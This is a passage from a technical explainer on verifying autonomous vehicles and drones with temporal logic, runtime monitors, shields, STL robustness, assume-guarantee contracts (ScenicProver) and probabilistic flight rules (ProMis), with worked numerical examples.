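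*First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, by Havelund, Peled and Ulus, presents DejaVu, a tool that reduces this overhead. DejaVu gives each new value the next binary number and stores sets of these numbers as binary decision diagrams, which are compact charts of yes-or-no questions about the bits. It combines two sets with a standard operation on their diagrams. To form the complement of a set, it swaps the diagram's final "yes" and "no" answers, which also accounts for the infinitely many values not yet seen.

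Experiments compared DejaVu with an earlier tool, MonPoly, on rules about computer files and queues. On a log of 1.1 million events, DejaVu took 37 seconds to check that only logged-in users accessed open files, and MonPoly took over 16 hours. On a rule that items leave a queue in the order they entered, DejaVu was slightly slower on the shorter log and crashed on the longer one, which MonPoly finished in 19 minutes.

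DejaVu could efficiently test whether two values are equal, but not whether one is smaller. The red-light rule needs such a comparison for t₁ − t₂ > 1. *Embedding monitoring of first order temporal logic* describes a later version, PyDejaVu, in which Python code can process the events before the temporal-logic monitor checks them. That code could do the subtraction and comparison.

### From a formula to a state machine

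Requirements in ordinary LTL look forwards. Suppose that whenever the car sees a pedestrian, it must be stopped now or within two steps. With p for "pedestrian seen" and s for "stopped", the formula is

φ = □(p → (s ∨ ○s ∨ ○○s))

When the pedestrian appears, a monitor can't yet evaluate this formula because the answer depends on the next two steps, but it can work out what the rest of the run must satisfy. If the car sees a pedestrian and is still driving, the rest must satisfy both φ and s ∨ ○s. If the car is still driving at the next step, the rest must satisfy φ and s. If it is still driving at the step after that, no continuation can satisfy the formula.

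Only four different requirements can ever remain, and they are the states of the machine:

| State | The rest of the run must satisfy | If stopped | If driving, pedestrian seen | If driving, no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | φ | Clear | Two left | Clear |
| Two left | φ and (s ∨ ○s) | Clear | One left | One left |
| One left | φ and s | Clear | Violated | Violated |
| Violated | nothing can | Violated | Violated | Violated |

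A second pedestrian who appears while the machine is in "Two left" doesn't need a separate countdown, since a stop that meets the first deadline also meets the second.

For "eventually the car is parked", the same procedure gives only two states, Waiting and Done. Waiting has no transition to a violation, because the car might still park at the next step, however long it has been circling. A finite trace can therefore confirm this requirement but not refute it. A finite trace can neither confirm nor refute an "always eventually" requirement, such as one that a patrol must keep returning.

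Machines for such formulas check infinite runs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a robot that must visit two offices infinitely often. The machine for this requirement has three states, and a run is correct if it returns to the first state infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a machine of this general type, but a monitor has only a finite part of the run to check. Bensalem and colleagues therefore give the parking claim a deadline, as Lamport suggested for liveness claims in general.

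### Playing against the environment

By the time the machine reaches "Violated", the car has already broken the rule. To prevent a violation, the system has to act earlier, while a safe response still exists. The monitor is guaranteed to detect a violation if its inputs are correct, but if the network misses the pedestrian, p stays false and the monitor reports nothing.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield from two state machines, one for the requirement and one for a coarse model of the environment. Together these define a game. In each round the environment chooses what happens, such as whether a pedestrian appears, and the system then chooses an action. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state.

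For a small example, suppose the car has speeds 0 to 3 and can change its speed by at most one level per step. One finds the lost positions by working backwards from "Violated":

- "One left" at speed 2 or 3 is lost, because the car will still be moving at the next step.
- "Two left" at speed 3 is lost, because even braking leads to "One left" at speed 2.
- "Clear" at speed 3 is not lost, because the car can brake to 2 and stop in time if a pedestrian then appears.

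No other position is lost, so the search ends. The shield allows an action only if it avoids the lost positions whatever the environment does. In "Clear" at speed 2, it forbids accelerating even though no pedestrian is in sight, because one might appear when the car reaches speed 3. If the run starts at speed 3 with a pedestrian in view, the shield can't prevent the violation, and the monitor can only report it two steps later.

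Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. Their game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can raise the level from 93 litres to 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100.

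The shield provably blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. It can either give the learning program a list of safe actions or correct the program's choice afterwards. A shield that corrects choices has to stay in place after training, even if the program was punished for unsafe choices, because nothing guarantees that the program has learned to avoid them.

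The guarantee holds only while events match the coarse model. Any departure, such as a car slowing by less than a full level on a wet road, counts as a win for the system in the game, so the shield guarantees nothing afterwards. The highway shield in Prebet and colleagues' study also relied on a model, but its ModelPlex formula came from a proof about continuous motion rather than a search of a finite game.

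### How strongly a signal satisfies a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to real-valued signals, such as distance and speed, and attaches time intervals to the temporal operators. Besides being true or false, each formula has a robustness value, which is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if not, as in the search for failures of the taxiing aircraft. This value distinguishes a car that stops 5 centimetres before an obstacle from one that stops 5 metres before it, although both satisfy "no collision".

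| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | the value of f |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always φ, from time a to b | the smallest value of φ in the interval |
| eventually φ, from time a to b | the largest value of φ in the interval |

For "φ until ψ", one takes each moment in the interval, finds the smaller of ψ's value there and φ's lowest value before it, and keeps the largest result.

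Suppose a car at 10 metres per second is 28 metres from an obstacle and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It must always stay at least 2 metres away, and at some time from 3 to 5 seconds its speed must be at most 0.5 metres per second.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 28 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Distance − 2 | 26 | 17 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Speed (m/s) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
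| 0.5 − speed | −9.5 | −7.5 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The "always" part has robustness 1, the smallest number in its row. The "eventually" part has robustness 0.5, the largest number from 3 seconds onwards. The whole requirement gets the smaller of the two, 0.5. If the car had started 1.5 metres closer, the "always" part would have robustness −0.5 and the requirement would fail. The comparison mixes metres with metres per second, so the result depends on the units unless the engineer rescales the values.

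### Verifying the robustness value

In 2023, Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, used these rules to prove STL requirements before deployment. Robustness consists of minima and maxima, and ReLU neurons can compute both exactly:

min(x, y) = ½·(R(x + y) − R(−x − y) − R(x − y) − R(y − x))

where R(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For x = 3 and y = 5 this gives ½·(8 − 0 − 0 − 2) = 3. A formula thus becomes a network, without any training. Hashemi and colleagues connected it to repeated copies of the controller and of a second network that predicts the vehicle's next state. The combined network turns a starting state into a robustness value, and a network verifier can bound that value over all starting states.

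| Task | Analysis | Robustness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control restores a safe gap | exact | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 s |
| Same task | approximate | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 s |
| Reach one region, avoid two others | exact | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 s |
| Same task | approximate | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | 35 s |

The exact and approximate analyses both proved the cruise-control requirement that whenever the gap becomes too small, it is large enough again within three steps. For the second task, only the exact analysis gave a proof, because the approximate range includes negative values. In a test where an object had to visit four regions in order, the requirement held when the last visit was due 8 to 9 steps after the third, but failed for some starting states when it was due 9 to 10 steps after.

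The proofs hold for a fixed number of steps, between 35 and 100 in these tasks, and don't cover the motion between steps. They apply to the network that predicts the vehicle's motion, not to the known equations that generated its training data.

### Training and checking robot policies

Robustness can also serve as a training goal, since a controller with a higher value satisfies the requirement by a wider margin. But the minimum and maximum have sharp corners that gradient-based training can't handle directly. *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks* (2022) therefore uses a smooth approximation that becomes more exact as its parameter β increases.

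A common smooth version of the maximum is (1/β)·ln(e^(βx) + e^(βy)). If the value for an "eventually" requirement is −0.5 at each of two moments, the requirement fails. The smooth value is −0.43 with β = 10 but +0.19 with β = 1, which wrongly suggests success. Checking whether a trained controller passes therefore still requires the exact value.

Programming mistakes in such formulas are easy to miss, because training continues even with a wrong gradient. In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) proved their smooth version and its derivative correct and generated the code from the proof. In a case study, a learning system using this code learned to satisfy a given STL requirement.

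Recent work applies temporal logic to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. *Logic-VLA* (2026) adds STL requirements to the instructions for a quadcopter, and *STeP* (2026) uses STL to plan a task, monitor it and replan. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) replaces the verbal instruction with a temporal-logic formula. A formula specifies the order and timing of a task more exactly than a sentence, but a network that receives one as input can still produce movements that violate it.

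Checking these robots is hard because their cameras produce images rather than facts such as "the cup is on the shelf". *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces such facts with distances between images. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a condition holds if the list is close enough to that of a reference image, such as one with the cup on the shelf. Temporal operators then combine these conditions. On several manipulation tasks, the monitor's verdicts agreed well with the true ones, but this agreement was shown only by experiment and depends on the network giving similar situations similar lists.

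*Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) extends monitoring to what may happen next. In its logic, a formula about the past determines which requirements apply now, and a formula about the future tests several predicted continuations against them. If a car has detected a pedestrian and not stopped since, the monitor would keep only predictions in which the car stops in time. The planner can then choose among these while there is still time to brake, but the pedestrian may do something that none of the predictions included.

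## Emergency braking and a drone: combining proofs with tests

Temporal-logic formulas can also describe the parts of a system separately, so engineers can prove some parts correct and test the others. Suppose a manufacturer must show a regulator that its car brakes early enough to stay more than five metres behind the car ahead in nearly all cases. The car measures the distance with a radar, a laser, and a camera whose images go through a neural network. The makers of the radar and the laser guarantee the accuracy of these sensors under certain conditions, but nobody guarantees the camera's. Proving the whole car correct is impractical because of the network, and testing the whole car makes no use of the makers' guarantees. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this situation and applies it to such a car and to a drone, both in simulation.

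### Contracts

A contract is a pair of formulas (A, G), where A is the component's assumption about its surroundings and G is its guarantee when A holds. A run satisfies the contract if "A implies G" is true of it. If A fails during a run, the run satisfies the contract whatever the component does.

The braking car has three main components. In slightly simplified form, their contracts guarantee the following on every run, with no assumptions:

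| Component | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Perception | the estimated distance is always within 0.1 metres of the true distance |
| Control | whenever the estimate is at most the buffer distance plus 0.1 metres, the command is to brake fully |
| Brakes | after a full-braking command, the speed one step later is 0.9 metres per second lower, or zero |

The contract for the whole car guarantees that the distance always exceeds 5 metres. It assumes that the car starts from rest with more than the buffer distance in front of it, and that both cars stay at or below 5.4 metres per second (about 19 kilometres per hour).

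Together, the three guarantees support the one for the whole car. When the true distance falls to the buffer distance, the estimate is at most 0.1 metres higher, so the control component brakes fully. The car then slows by 0.9 metres per second at every step and stops within six steps, even from its top speed. If the buffer is long enough, the distance is still more than 5 metres when the car stops.

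Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, explain why companies want such contracts. A company can order a component from a supplier and know in advance that the finished system will meet its specification, provided the component satisfies its contract. The company doesn't have to know how the component works. Engineers can treat a neural network as this kind of component.

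### Calculating with contracts

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For example, a contract for a sensor accurate to 0.05 metres in all weather refines a contract for accuracy to 0.1 metres in dry weather. Any component that satisfies the stricter contract can replace one that satisfies the looser contract.

Composition produces the contract for two connected components. If their contracts are (A, G) and (A′, G′), the combined guarantee is that both "A implies G" and "A′ implies G′" hold. The combined assumption is

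(A and A′) or (A and not G) or (A′ and not G′)

The last two cases cover components that break their contracts. Suppose the perception component gives a wildly wrong distance, and the control component assumes a correct one. If the assumption were only "A and A′", the whole system would not have to meet its guarantee, because the control component's assumption is unmet. With the extra cases, the run counts as a violation.

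The combined formulas still mention internal quantities, such as the estimated distance, which a user of the whole car never sees. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that removes them. Suppose a controller assumes that the estimate d is at least 10 metres and guarantees a speed of at most d/10. If d is always within 0.1 metres of the true distance D, then D ≥ 10.1 is enough to ensure d ≥ 10, and the speed is at most D/10 + 0.01. Pacti makes the assumption stricter and the guarantee looser, so the result may be weaker than the exact composition but is still correct.

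Pacti can also compute a quotient, the contract of a missing component. It originally handled only formulas without time. In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) extended it to a fragment of LTL that has starting conditions, "always" and "always eventually". In their own emergency-braking example, the car's next speed in metres per second may be at most the distance in metres minus 1, and the car follows its commanded speed to within 0.5. The missing supervisor can therefore keep the car within the limit by commanding at most the distance minus 1.5, which is 3.5 metres per second at 5 metres.

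Their example also requires the car to drive at 1.5 metres per second or more infinitely often. This is possible only if the road is clear infinitely often, so Narter and colleagues assume that there are infinitely many moments with neither an urgent hazard nor a warning. Assuming only that every urgent hazard and every warning ends would be too weak, because the two could alternate forever and the car would never move.

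### Runs that end

A simulated run has a last step, where "next" has nothing to refer to. Logics for finite runs therefore have two versions of the operator. At the last step, "strong next φ" is false and "weak next φ" is true. With strong next, every finite run violates the formula "always, the next speed is no higher than the current one" at its last step, even if the car stays parked throughout.

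ScenicProver uses LeanLTL (Vin, Miller and Fremont, 2025), a library that supports both versions as well as infinite runs. It is written for Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. LeanLTL formulas can contain arithmetic, whereas ordinary LTL treats "the distance is below 100" as a single symbol that is either true or false. Ordinary LTL therefore can't derive that a distance must eventually be below 100 if it falls by at least 1 at every step until it reaches zero.

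One example in *LeanLTL* is a proof that a number n is always at least 5 if it starts at 5 and is squared at every step. Like the invariant proofs for the highway car, it uses induction. The induction step only requires showing that if n ≥ 5, then n² ≥ 5, which Lean's automatic arithmetic can prove.

Fully automatic tools usually allow only arithmetic that an algorithm can decide. The braking car example needs more than that, because the number of steps the car takes to stop is its speed divided by 0.9, rounded up, and no algorithm can decide all statements of nonlinear arithmetic with rounding. In a proof assistant, a person can supply the proof steps that the automatic procedures can't find.

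### Three kinds of evidence

ScenicProver gives each contract a lower bound p on the probability that a run satisfies it, and a confidence c in that bound. The evidence can be a set of tests, a proof or an assumption.

**Tests.** The user describes the surroundings in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. A Scenic program might specify how often it rains and how wide the car ahead may be. ScenicProver draws scenes from this distribution, simulates each one and counts the runs that satisfy the contract. It then computes p by the Clopper–Pearson method. If k of n runs passed, p is the pass probability at which the chance of k or more passes would be exactly 1 − c. With no failures, that chance is pⁿ, which gives

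p = (1 − c)^(1/n)

This is Kalra and Paddock's formula, solved for the reliability p. For 1,000 tests without a failure and a confidence of 99.9%, p is 0.001^(1/1000), or 99.31%. A single failure would lower p to 99.08%.

The tests must be a random sample. A search that steers towards failures, like the one VerifAI can run on the taxiing aircraft, is better at finding faults, but its counts can't be used in this formula. ScenicProver also fixes the number of tests in advance, because a user who stopped testing as soon as the result looked good would get a bound that is too high.

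**Proofs.** A proof covers every run, so p is 1. ScenicProver translates the component and its contract into a Lean theorem, and the user supplies the proof. The translation works only for components written in a small, loop-free subset of the language, which includes arithmetic, rounding, minimum and maximum.

The user can also assume that a contract holds with a given probability and confidence, for example because a sensor's maker specifies its accuracy. An assumption can serve as a placeholder while the team decides how to obtain evidence. ScenicProver doesn't check assumptions, but it lists them in the assurance case it prints at the end, together with the proofs and tests behind each claim.

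### Adding up the risks

Suppose perception satisfies its contract in at least 98% of runs, and the brakes satisfy theirs in at least 97%. In the worst case, the failures occur in different runs, so 5% of runs contain a failure and both contracts hold in the other 95%. In general, two bounds p₁ and p₂ combine to

p₁ + p₂ − 1

This is valid regardless of how the failures are related. The combined bound gets weaker as the number of components grows, so ten components with a bound of 99% each give only 90%. ScenicProver uses the same rule when it combines two contracts for the same component. Refinement leaves both p and c unchanged.

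Vin and colleagues assume that all pieces of evidence are independent and multiply the confidences, so two bounds at 99.9% give a combined confidence of 99.8001%. The assumption hardly matters at these levels, since a calculation that allows for any dependence gives 99.8%. With or without the assumption, the confidences cover only chance variation from sampling, not a simulator error that could affect every test result at once.

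*High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* (Nuzzo, 2024) describes related research in which the contracts themselves contain probabilities.

### Testing only where nothing is proved

Vin and colleagues introduced an operator called the weak merge. It combines the contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) into one that assumes "A₁ or A₂" and guarantees "G₁ or G₂". This is weaker than requiring each guarantee wherever its own assumption holds, but the two requirements are equivalent when the guarantees are the same.

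For the braking car, both contracts guarantee an accurate distance. One assumes good conditions, in which the radar and laser specifications apply, and the other assumes all remaining conditions. If the guarantee is proved for good conditions, ScenicProver needs to simulate only the rest. It samples a scene and checks the weather and the width of the car ahead. If the conditions are good, it counts the scene as a pass; otherwise, it runs the simulation. This saves time only if the conditions can be determined from the starting scene.

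Suppose the proof covers 53% of scenes. Simulations are then needed only for the other 47%, so 1,000 simulations count as about 1,000/0.47 = 2,128 scenes. If none of them fails, the lower bound on the probability of success at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/2128), or 99.68%, compared with 99.31% for 1,000 ordinary tests. The upper bound on the failure probability therefore falls from 0.69% to 0.32%.

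One can also combine the two parts in a weighted sum. The proved part contributes 0.53 × 1 and the tested part 0.47 × 0.9931, which again gives 99.68%. Unlike the counting method, this calculation requires the exact share of good scenes.

### The braking car

In the study, each of the three sensors is a simple model that adds an error to the true distance from the simulator. The radar sometimes reads too high when the car ahead is narrow, and the laser sometimes reads too low in rain or snow. The camera always has a small random error. The perception component outputs the median of the three readings.

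The radar's contract assumes that the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's assumes clear weather. If both assumptions hold, two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, and so is the median, whatever the camera reads. For example, if the true distance is 20 metres and the readings are 20.05, 19.93 and 31, the median is 20.05. Vin and colleagues proved this bound on the median in Lean. They also proved that the control component brakes when it should, and that the components' contracts together imply the contract for the whole car. They assumed that the brakes satisfy their contract in at least 99% of runs, with 99.9% confidence.

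The good conditions make up about 35% of the scenes. The team compared an analysis that uses the weak merge with one that tests perception in all conditions, and gave each 8 hours of simulation. The counts below exclude runs that the tool rejected.

| | Tests in all conditions | Proof for good conditions, tests for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Scenes counted without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
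| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Passes among all counted | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row follows from the composition rule: 92.55 + 99 − 100 = 91.55, and 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59. Vin and colleagues report that the analysis with the weak merge gave a better bound after 15 minutes than the other analysis did after 8 hours.

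However, most of this improvement can't come from the weak merge. Counting more scenes moves the lower bound closer to the measured pass rate but shouldn't change the pass rate itself. In the analysis with the weak merge, perception failed in 5.4% of the simulated runs. If it never fails in good conditions, which make up 34% of the counted scenes, it fails in about 3.6% of all scenes. The tests in all conditions should then have produced about 128 failures, but they produced 220, far more than chance would explain. Perception would have to fail more often in good conditions than in bad ones to account for the extra failures, so the two analyses probably differed in some other way. With 128 failures, the tests alone would have given a bound of about 94.4% for the whole car, and the weak merge would have added only about 0.2 percentage points.

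Both analyses also test a stricter condition than the regulator's. A run fails if the distance estimate is ever more than 0.1 metres off, even if the car never comes near the one ahead. Direct tests of the 5-metre claim might have given a much higher bound than either analysis did. The assumption about the brakes also caps the bound for the whole car at 99%, however much testing is done.

### The drone

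The drone flies along a wall in windy conditions in a simulator called AirSim. It estimates its position using satellite navigation and visual-inertial odometry, which combines camera images with motion sensor data. Satellite readings are sometimes far off when reception is poor. Strong wind tilts the drone, and the odometry then loses track of features on the ground.

The contract for the whole drone has a safety part and a progress part. For safety, the drone must always stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor. For progress, it must move closer to the wall whenever it is at least 5.5 metres from it, and closer to the floor whenever it is at least 5 metres from it. A drone that hovers far from both therefore violates the contract.

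The threshold of 5.5 metres follows from the component contracts. The controller limits the approach speed, in metres per second, to the measured distance minus 3.2, up to a maximum of 2. The limit reaches this maximum at a reading of 5.2 metres. In good conditions the reading is wrong by at most 0.3 metres, so at a true distance of 5.5 metres the reading is at least 5.2 and the drone can approach at full speed. Another contract limits how far wind and delay can make the drone depart from its commands, which ensures that it does get closer.

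The team assumed the contracts for the two sensors and for the drone's response to commands, each within limits on reception or wind. They proved the contracts for the controller and the median filter in Lean. The resulting proof for the whole drone covers the 53% of scenes in which all the conditions hold.

| After 8 hours | Tests of the whole drone | Proof for good conditions, tests for the rest |
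|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Scenes counted in total | 1,752 | 3,718 |
| Failures | 0 | 0 |
| Lower bound at 99.9% confidence | 99.61% | 99.81% |

This comparison is cleaner than the one for the car, because the baseline tests the actual claim and neither analysis found a failure. The difference comes entirely from the number of scenes, with 1752 giving 0.001^(1/1752) = 99.61% and 3718 giving 0.001^(1/3718) = 99.81%.

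Each simulation took about 16 seconds, so tests alone would have needed about 17 hours to reach the same bound. The proofs saved around nine hours of computing, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how long they take to write. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the proofs for the braking car by hand. For the drone, which is about as complex, the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. Lean checked both sets, and because ScenicProver generates the theorem statements itself, the agent couldn't prove an easier theorem instead.

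The progress part is a weak claim about mission success. The drone's task is to fly along the wall, but the contract concerns only its distance from the wall and the floor. A drone that came within 5.4 metres of the wall and 4.9 metres of the floor, then hovered there, would satisfy it. The progress part is also a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because it is a claim about each step of a finite run, so a single run is enough to test it.

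### What the bounds depend on

The improvement for the drone depends on the three assumed contracts being almost perfect. If each holds in only 99.9% of runs in good conditions, the bound for those conditions falls from 100% to 99.7%, and the overall bound falls from 99.81% to about 99.65%. At 99.8% each, the overall bound falls to about 99.49%, which is below the 99.61% from tests alone. The tests have a similar weakness, since the simulated sensors were designed to behave well in good conditions. Only measurements on real sensors could show how often the specifications fail.

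No neural network ran in either study. The car's camera stands in for a learned component, and its error is small, random and unrelated to what is in the image. A real network could misjudge the distance to every white lorry, for instance, and the tests would reveal this only if the simulated scenes contained white lorries and the network processed their images. ScenicProver can run a network as a black box, but these results don't show how well the method would work with one.

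The bounds also depend on how often each kind of scene occurs. For the drone, it is easy to adjust for a change in how often conditions are good. In the scenes outside the good conditions, 1,738 runs without a failure give a bound of 99.60%. A drone in a windier region, where only 20% of flights have good conditions, would have a bound of about 99.68%, as long as the mix of bad conditions stayed the same. If the wind there were also stronger than any in the simulated scenes, the tests would give no bound.

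Vin and colleagues want engineers to be able to retest only the components that have changed. This works for proofs, which cover all runs. Test results are harder to reuse, because their bounds can be combined only if they refer to the same distribution of runs, and that distribution depends on the whole system. If a new controller follows the car ahead more closely, the perception component operates in different situations from those in the old tests, so the old bound no longer strictly applies, even though the sensors are the same.

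Each bound applies to a single run of limited length. If a long inspection flight consisted of 100 such runs, each with a failure probability of up to 0.19%, the probability of a failure during the flight could be as high as 19%.

A proof can be correct and still prove the wrong statement. In Vin and colleagues' assurance case for the braking car, the formula for the median compares the first and second readings twice and never the first and third. For readings of 20, 31 and 20 metres, it gives 31 instead of 20. This may be only a misprint, and the formula still gives an accurate distance in good conditions if the camera isn't the second sensor. But if the formula were in the contract, Lean would accept a proof that the component computes it, even though the engineer meant the median, because Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement it is given.

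Vin and colleagues acknowledge that both case studies are simplified and that the test results hold only for the simulated system. They leave the difference between simulation and reality, and a larger industrial case study, to future work. They also plan to add automatic provers and analysis tools for neural networks, and to have the software derive component contracts from the requirements for the whole system.

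## Whole drone missions: rules in first-order logic and DARPA's ANSR programme

A drone that delivers parcels or searches a city must also obey rules about places, such as keeping away from crowds and staying within its operator's sight, whereas the drone in the ScenicProver study only had to fly along a wall. First-order logic suits these rules because one clause with a variable can cover every location on a map. But maps are inexact and neural networks make mistakes in interpreting images, so the facts used in the clauses are uncertain.

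### Flight rules with probabilities

Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, present ProMis, which computes how likely each place is to satisfy a set of flight rules. An operator writes the rules in a probabilistic version of Prolog, a programming language from 1972 that uses first-order logic. With the names made plainer, one of their examples is:

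acceptable(X) if not change(X) and distance(X, building) > 50

acceptable(X) if over(X, park) and distance(X, main road) < 15

The drone may be at location X if satellite images show no recent change there and the nearest building is more than 50 metres away. It may also be there if X is over a park and within 15 metres of a main road.

ProMis estimates the distances from many slightly altered copies of a map. The experiments used 50 copies of part of OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, with the features shifted at random, typically by about 3 metres in each direction. The distance from X to the nearest building varies from copy to copy, and the mean and variance of the 50 values define a normal distribution.

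Neural networks can supply facts that the map lacks. Kohaut and colleagues trained one, ChangeFormer, to compare two satellite images of the same area and output, for each pixel, the probability that something there has changed. ProMis uses this number directly as the probability of change(X).

### The two rules worked by hand

Suppose the estimates for one location are as follows.

| Condition | Estimate | Probability that the condition holds |
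|---|---|---|
| No change | change has probability 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Building more than 50 m away | 52 m, standard deviation 2 m | 0.841 |
| Over a park | probability 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Main road less than 15 m away | 9 m, standard deviation 3 m | 0.977 |

The first rule holds with probability 0.85 × 0.841 = 0.715, and the second with probability 0.6 × 0.977 = 0.586. The probability that at least one of them holds is 1 − (1 − 0.715)·(1 − 0.586), or 88.2%.

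ProMis reaches the same number with a general formula:

P(c | x) = Σᵤ Πₐ P(a = u(a))

Here c stands for the rules and x for the location. Each u assigns true or false to every condition a so that the rules hold. Four conditions have 16 combinations, and 7 of these satisfy at least one rule. The formula multiplies the probabilities within each of the 7 combinations and adds the products.

Multiplying is correct only if the conditions are independent. If the whole map is off by a few metres, the building and the road are both misplaced, so their errors are related. If the rules may not be independent, and their individual probabilities are 0.715 and 0.586, the probability that at least one holds could be anywhere from 0.715 to 1. The result also depends on the network's probabilities being accurate. If places that ChangeFormer scores at 0.15 have changed 30% of the time, the first rule's probability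 falls from 0.715 to 0.589.

Repeating the calculation across the map gives what Kohaut and colleagues call a probabilistic mission landscape, which a planner can use to choose a route. The landscape gives a probability for each place but not for a whole route. A route's probability can be much lower than the probability at any single place along it, because the risks at those places can add up, like those of ScenicProver's components.

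### What the ProMis experiments cover

Kohaut and colleagues wrote one longer set of rules and applied it unchanged to a city park, a bay on the Baltic Sea, a large road junction and the tracks near a railway station. In clear weather, the operator can see the drone up to 100 metres away, or 400 metres over the bay. Fog has a probability of 10% and reduces the range to 50 metres. At 80 metres over land, the drone is therefore in sight with probability 90%. A place is acceptable if the drone is in sight, weighs less than 25 kilograms and has enough charge to return. Places over parks or close to certain roads and railways are acceptable whenever the drone can return, even if it is out of sight.

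The battery rule contains a mistake that the calculation doesn't flag. The drone starts with a charge of about 90%, and each metre of flight changes the charge by −0.1 percentage points on average, with a spread of 0.2. If the spread is a standard deviation, the battery has a 31% chance of gaining charge as the drone flies. At a distance of one kilometre, the return trip needs more than twice the available charge on average, yet the model gives the drone a 39% chance of getting back. The rules are only an illustration, and anyone who spots the mistake can correct it by editing one line, which isn't possible with a mistake in a network's weights.

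In a test, the ChangeFormer network missed some construction sites and found a building that was not on OpenStreetMap. Kohaut and colleagues also had the language model DeepSeek translate an operator's English instructions into clauses. The compiler rejects badly formed clauses but accepts well-formed clauses that state the wrong rule.

ProMis is still too slow for scenes that change quickly. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of locations, so doubling the resolution in both directions quadruples it. Choosing extra locations where the landscape varies most reduces the number needed. The team measured accuracy by comparing coarse landscapes with a finer one that ProMis had also computed. They did not fly a drone or check how often real locations satisfied the rules, so the experiments don't show whether a location that scores 95% complies 95% of the time.

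### Assured Autonomy

A full mission also depends on what the drone detects and how it moves. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, has run two programmes on guarantees for such systems. The first, Assured Autonomy, aimed to guarantee the safety of systems with learned components, both before and during operation. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, gave these targets as illustrations and asked applicants to propose their own:

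| Measure | Level in 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of a system that tools can verify | 10 or more | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components in that system | none | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Computing overhead of monitors | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth | a hundredth | a thousandth |

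Conditional evidence supports a claim only while certain conditions hold. The plan was for monitors to check these conditions and for software to re-evaluate the assurance case as the system ran. Neema's example was an unmanned ship that must follow the international rules for avoiding collisions while it trails another vessel.

The schedule ran from 2018 to 2022. The target of 100 dimensions still looks ambitious in 2026. The networks in that year's ARCH-COMP competition had at most 12 inputs, although the number of inputs is only a rough guide to the size of the whole system.

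### The assured region

In 2022, DARPA invited proposals for Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). "Neuro-symbolic" systems combine neural networks with explicit knowledge, such as rules, maps or equations. DARPA named first-order logic, LTL, differential equations and finite state machines as possible forms for this knowledge. It wanted to derive claims about safety and mission success.

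Monitors with a fallback already existed, but DARPA argued that a system can't complete its mission if an unreliable network keeps triggering the fallback. The monitor for the taxiing aircraft had this problem because it would eventually have aborted almost every long run. DARPA hypothesised that networks fail partly because they lack background knowledge and treat related observations as independent. A system given the positions of the walls, for example, can reject a detection that puts a car inside one.

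ANSR's assurance teams had to translate each combination of networks and symbolic knowledge into a form that tools can analyse. The analysis should identify an "assured region", the part of the system's possible behaviour that is proven to meet the specification. The teams had to estimate and reduce the risk in the remaining "regions of no-assurance". The assured region should cover as much as possible of the "expected mission region", the conditions and behaviour that the mission is likely to involve.

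For example, suppose a drone must stop at least 5 metres short of any obstacle. It sees every obstacle within the current visibility, reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At 12 metres per second, it travels 6 metres before it reacts and 18 while it brakes, so it needs at least 29 metres of visibility. If visibility during the mission is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 60 metres, the proof covers 31/40 of the expected conditions.

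| Top speed | Required margin | Visibility needed | Expected conditions covered |
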